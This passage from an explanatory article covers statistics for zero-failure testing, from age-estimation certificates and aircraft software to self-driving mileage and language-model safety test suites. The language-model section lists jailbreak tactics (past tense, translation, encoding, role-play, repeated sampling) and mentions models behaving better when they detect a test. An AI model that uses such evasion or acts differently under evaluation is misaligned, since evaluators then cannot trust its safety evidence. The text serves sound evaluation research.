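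Software with a 1.7% failure rate would have had only a 0.4% chance of getting through Paravision's 318 cases without a failure. The two tests used different people and photographs, so the results don't show that Paravision's product is better than Dermalog's. NIST's figures are more useful to a buyer comparing products, because NIST tests every algorithm on the same photographs and publishes bad results as well as good ones. They are weaker evidence of how a product will perform in a particular shop, where the cameras and customers may be quite different from those in NIST's tests.

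### Standards without a failure rate

The international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566, is still incomplete. Part 1, published in 2025, is a general framework for age-assurance systems. Part 3, released as a public draft in September 2026, offers guidance for comparing systems that verify, estimate or infer a person's age (McConvey, 2026, *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis*). A vendor's statement that its product follows the standard therefore does not replace a failure rate, confidence level and number of cases.

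Regulators of age checks have been less willing than nuclear regulators to name a figure. Ofcom requires online checks to be "highly effective" but sets no maximum miss rate. The Age Check Certification Scheme's pass mark is an average error of no more than two years in each group, but a system can meet it and still make a few large errors that let a child through. Until a regulator sets a limit, a shop has to choose its own, for instance based on how many illegal sales it is prepared to risk.

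### Questions to put to a certificate

Certificates are easier to compare at the same confidence level. The table applies the exact formula to the main results above, assuming the cases are independent and representative.

| Test | Cases without a failure | Confidence quoted | Limit at that confidence | Limit at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeness B | 395 tests | 98% | 0.99% | 0.76% |
| Hinkley Point C, if the planned run is clean | 50,000 tests | 99% | 0.0092% | 0.0060% |
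| FIDO, false acceptances, 245 people | 29,890 pairs | 80% | 0.0054% | 0.010% |
| FIDO, false rejections, 25 people | 25 people | 80% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Paravision | 318 people | None | None | 0.94% |

The last column is only a starting point. A buyer or regulator should also ask the certifier:

1. What counted as a failure, and who decided? The answer should cover crashes, unreadable photographs and late responses, and its date should be earlier than the first run. If the tester accepted any oddities afterwards, the certificate should list them.
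2. How many independent cases came from the group the claim is about? For a till, this means separate people under 18. Extra photographs of them don't count, and 19-year-olds count only with an argument for including them.
3. What failure rate does the result rule out, and at what confidence? "100%" or "no errors" is not an answer. Anyone who knows the number of cases can work out the limit by dividing three by it.
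4. How did the tester choose the cases, and which people or photographs did the tester leave out? A good answer describes the customers and cameras that the test was meant to represent, and gives the number of people the system could not register.
5. How many people did the software stop unnecessarily at the same threshold? Without this figure, a clean record could belong to software that stops everyone.
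6. Which version did the tester run, and is it the one on sale? The threshold and the type of camera should match too.
7. How many times did the vendor try? The count should include abandoned runs and earlier versions, and say what the vendor learned from each.
8. Which figures did the laboratory measure itself? A certificate may print a vendor's declared rate beside the laboratory's own, as FIDO's lower levels allow, and only the second is independent evidence.
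9. Did anyone try to fool the system? If so, the certificate should list the methods and report the results separately from those for ordinary users.

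## When failures are too rare for testing alone

Cutting the claimed failure rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many test cases. The photographs for an age-estimation test cost about £150,000 for a limit of 0.1%, so they would cost £1.5 million for 0.01% and £15 million for 0.001%. The 0.001% limit would also require 300,000 willing children, and the assessor might not find that many. A failure rate of 0.1% is probably acceptable for a shop, but software that brought down 0.1% of flights would cause an average of one crash a day at an airport with 1,000 daily flights.

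### Aircraft software

The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

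Testing cannot get anywhere near that figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through a requirement that software have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, a zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

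Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the software must see it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it an even chance of running another billion hours without one.

The waits are so long partly because flight software handles ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli show that systems are much easier to test if they rarely have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a day, the average wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. Age estimation has a similar advantage. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could process 300,000 photographs in a little over eight hours, so the difficulty is finding the children.

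In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant only that no kind of evidence can support claims beyond some limit, which depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, but the weak point then becomes the simulator or the program that checks the answers. If the checker overlooks a kind of failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases, even a billion cases without a detected failure cannot show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

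According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 "highly recommends" statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Repairs and backup programs

Engineers have tried to work around this problem by testing a program, fixing each fault as it appears, and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

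Progress slows because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units during testing. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing in total.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

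Showing that joint failures are rare enough is as hard as testing a single program to the same standard. Suppose each version in a three-version system fails once in 100,000 hours, and the whole system fails once in 10 million hours. The system would most likely run for 100 years without a joint failure, and its owners might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then think the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

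### How far a self-driving car has to drive

In 2016 the same arithmetic reached self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to match human drivers. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a test case, the standard formula gives

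N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Less serious events are common enough to test. The table applies the formula to three of the human rates that Kalra and Paddock give.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, at 95% confidence |
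|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they allow for no deaths. A car twice as safe as the average human driver has only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death. A test planned from the start to allow one death needs 435 million miles, and one that allows two needs 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a car's death rate to within 20% if that rate is close to the human one.

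The figure of 12.5 years reflects the small test fleets of its time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that the death rate was below about 15 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate. If there had been no injuries, it would have been more than enough to support a claim about injuries. A commercial service with 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years, but it would do so with paying passengers, after someone had already decided that the cars were safe enough.

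A mileage total can also mislead. In the tests that Kalra and Paddock describe, a trained driver almost always sat ready to take over, so those miles show how safe the car and driver were together. Developers also update the software during testing, and miles driven by an old version count as evidence for the new one only if the new one is at least as safe.

The human rate also has to come from comparable driving. RAND's figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Without motorcycles the human rate is lower, so self-driving cars would have to drive more miles to show that they match it. Assessors need to compare a taxi service confined to slow city streets with human drivers on those streets.

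### Test suites for language models

Developers of language models often test them on a fixed list of harmful requests and report how many the model complied with. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the zero-failure formula to eight widely used test suites. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that may benefit if developers decide they need more testing, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

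AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure. After a clean result, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 0.57%, or one in 174. If people sent the model a million such requests a day, it could give up to 5,700 harmful answers a day without exceeding that limit.

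The suites do better on common kinds of harm. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. That count slightly overstates their coverage, because the longest suite, with 2,100 questions, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and doesn't measure how often a model does something harmful. None of the eight has the 2,995 prompts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of completing even 100,000 prompts without a failure.

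Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to only 56%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result raises it to 93%.

A single harmful answer can even count in a model's favour. If the model's rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, one harmful answer out of 520 raises the probability of the lower rate to 87%, because a model at the higher rate would give about five on average. With possible rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result makes the higher rate more likely, at 61%.

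Kaur concludes that these suites are useful for common harms but far too short for rare ones, and that for the rarest harms developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for longer lists. This conclusion is numerically sound, but even a list of the right length has a problem that the formula can't fix.

### Why a list of prompts is not a sample

The prompts in these suites are not a sample of real use, so a clean result doesn't put a limit on the failure rate in real use. Suite writers often produce many variations on a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, much as age-estimation software tends to repeat its mistakes on photographs of the same person. In one of Kaur's illustrations, with 25 prompts per template and only a weak correlation between them, a suite provides only as much evidence as a set of independent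 prompts less than a third its size. For AdvBench, that would raise the limit from 0.57% to about 2%.

Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. The prompts in the suites resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Kaur acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the questions came from ordinary users and the suites are supposed to resemble attacks. Checking whether they do would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

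Attackers also adapt. If a model refuses a request, they can put it in the past tense, translate it, encode it or present it as role-play until one version works. A fixed list of test prompts can't include tricks that people invent after it is published. A developer can also train a model to refuse the listed wording without making it refuse the same request in other words.

Someone can get a harmful answer just by repeating a request, because most language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a request succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

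This randomness makes it important to say what counts as a case. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its model Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. A claim about what users will experience needs the number of harmful responses, rather than the number of prompts that produced them.

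The result also depends on how reliably harmful answers are detected. Many test suites are too long for people to read every answer, so developers use another program to judge them. If that program detects only half of the harmful answers, a test of 520 prompts in which it flags none supports an upper limit of about 1.1% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 0.57%.

### Skilled attackers instead of longer lists

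A *red team*, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, can provide much stronger evidence per test than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red team can break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptably safe one in 10%. If one campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe improve by a factor of nine. With a fixed list, it would take about 4,400 answers, all harmless, to shift the odds by the same factor toward a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

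A red team that breaks almost every model, safe or unsafe, provides much less evidence of safety when it fails. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns improve the odds that a model is safe by less than the single campaign in the first example. Developers tend to report the success rate against unsafe models, which doesn't distinguish between the two teams.

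To estimate the 90%, the developer must run the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. The figure for safe models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is safe. A campaign counts as one case, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the previous answer.

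A failed red-team campaign is evidence about the particular kind of unsafe model the team practised on. It does not give a failure rate for ordinary users, and it is weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

### Calculating the chance of a rare answer

An assessor with access to a language model's internals can sometimes calculate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for one to appear. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single fixed prompt.

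A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In principle, an assessor could calculate the chance of a harmful answer by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful ones, but there are far too many possible answers to check.

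Nazeri and colleagues search a small part of the list. They first compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful ones. If the beginning of an answer is already harmful, they count every possible ending as harmful too. They then add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they found. The true probability of a harmful answer cannot be lower than this total, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it.

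For example, suppose the search finds two harmful answers, with probabilities of two in 10 million and three in 10 million. The chance of a harmful answer to that prompt is then at least one in two million. A tester who kept repeating the prompt would need up to two million answers, on average, to see a harmful one. In an example from the paper, ordinary sampling at one setting of the model's randomness produced no harmful answers, so it could not rule out a true rate of zero.

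An assessor can now disprove, without running billions of tries, a vendor's claim that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt less than once in a billion tries. The lower limit on the rate of harmful answers has no confidence level because it is certain, as long as the program that labels the answers does so correctly.

But the method can't show that the claim is true. If the search finds nothing, the lower limit is zero, and the assessor has to sample answers to get an upper limit. The number of samples needed still grows as 1/p. The search also covers only one prompt at a time and requires access to the model's internal activity, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

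### Combining a clean test with earlier evidence

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system may need fewer cases. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor makes only a limited statement about the failure rate instead of choosing a full prior. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and is least favourable to the system.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before the test, that a system fails in at most one case in 10,000. The claim to be shown is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior has two parts:

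- A 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. A better system would be even more likely to pass, so a pass would be stronger evidence for it.
- A 10% chance that the failure rate is just above 1 in 1,000. A system this bad breaks the claim by the smallest possible margin, so the test has the most trouble catching it.

After N cases without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

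0.9 × 0.9999ᴺ / (0.9 × 0.9999ᴺ + 0.1 × 0.999ᴺ)

For this to reach 99%, the first term in the denominator has to be at least 99 times the second, so (0.9999/0.999)ᴺ must be at least 11. Taking logarithms gives N = 2,663. The standard formula requires 4,603 cases for 99% confidence in the same limit.

Software that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 7% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 1% for the 4,603-case test. The assessor accepts this higher risk because they are 90% confident that the software fails much less often than that.

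The table shows how the number of cases depends on the assessor's starting confidence.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Cases for a 95% probability | Cases for a 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 3,564 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |
| 95% | 0 | 1,834 |
| Standard formula, no prior | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the assessor's starting confidence is weak, the test is longer than the standard one, because the method assumes the worst about whatever that confidence doesn't cover. For a 99% probability, the prior reduces the number of test cases only if the starting confidence is above about 61%. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence and wants 95% needs no test.

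Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question about cars. Someone who is 90% confident before any testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human. Someone who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

Under this method, if the assessor has vouched only for a rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of clean cases will support a lower limit. A failure during testing can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. The least favourable prior is then one in which good systems practically never fail, so a failure suggests that the system is a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, a single death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

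### Where would the 90% come from?

One objection is that the starting confidence needs evidence of its own, a point Littlewood and Strigini made in 1993. They doubted that strong confidence in software is usually justified, because claims for particular development methods rarely come with much data.

They also calculated how much confidence a developer's record provides. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a vendor would need eight successes in eight similar projects. In the example above, a success is a product that fails in at most one case in 10,000. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 29,956 cases without a failure per product, or about 240,000 for all eight, to save 1,940 cases on the ninth. This only makes sense if the earlier products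 have already built up those cases in ordinary use, with someone checking the results.

Machine learning makes the objection stronger. An engineer may be able to prove mathematically that a small conventional program meets its specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that such methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Learning methods also tend to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations to do better in common ones. So an assessor has little reason to start out confident that a neural network's failures are very rare.

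Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on a different part of the system. A self-driving car can have a separate safety monitor that stops it when an obstacle gets too close. The monitor may be simple enough to verify without machine learning. This works well for some machines, but an age check has no obvious equivalent, because no simple program can tell that a 17-year-old's estimated age of 26 is wrong.

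Assessors can also make a weaker claim. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) replaces the claim about a failure rate with one about whether a system will get through a limited period without an accident. In the simplest version of the method, the assessor states only how likely the system is to have no dangerous design faults. The table shows how high that probability must be for a 95% chance that the next period will be free of accidents.

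| Length of the next period, compared with safe operation so far | Starting probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

An assessor who is modestly confident in an algorithm can allow a short trial, and each period without failure justifies a longer one. But to predict safety far beyond the record, the assessor must start almost as confident as they need to end up, so the record adds very little.

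The operator also has to control how fast the fleet grows. With a starting probability of 92% and a fixed number of vehicles, one safe year covers the next five. If the operator adds vehicles at a steady rate from the beginning, the same year covers only about the next 17 months, because the growing fleet reaches the permitted distance sooner.

Bishop and colleagues concede that a complex system based on machine learning is unlikely to have no dangerous faults. They suggest that, over a short period, confidence in a very low failure rate can have nearly the same effect as confidence that there are no such faults. Their method suits a vehicle in a mine or a factory better than a car on public roads, where the surroundings are more varied and the software changes more often.

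Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a software change requires. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles required under its prior. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the software is 100 times safer than a human.

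Strigini co-wrote the 1993 objection and both replies, and much of the objection still holds. The replies reduce the starting confidence that an assessor needs, but someone still has to justify that confidence. Under the simplest version of the 2022 method, a single accident caused by a design fault also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system was not free of dangerous faults.
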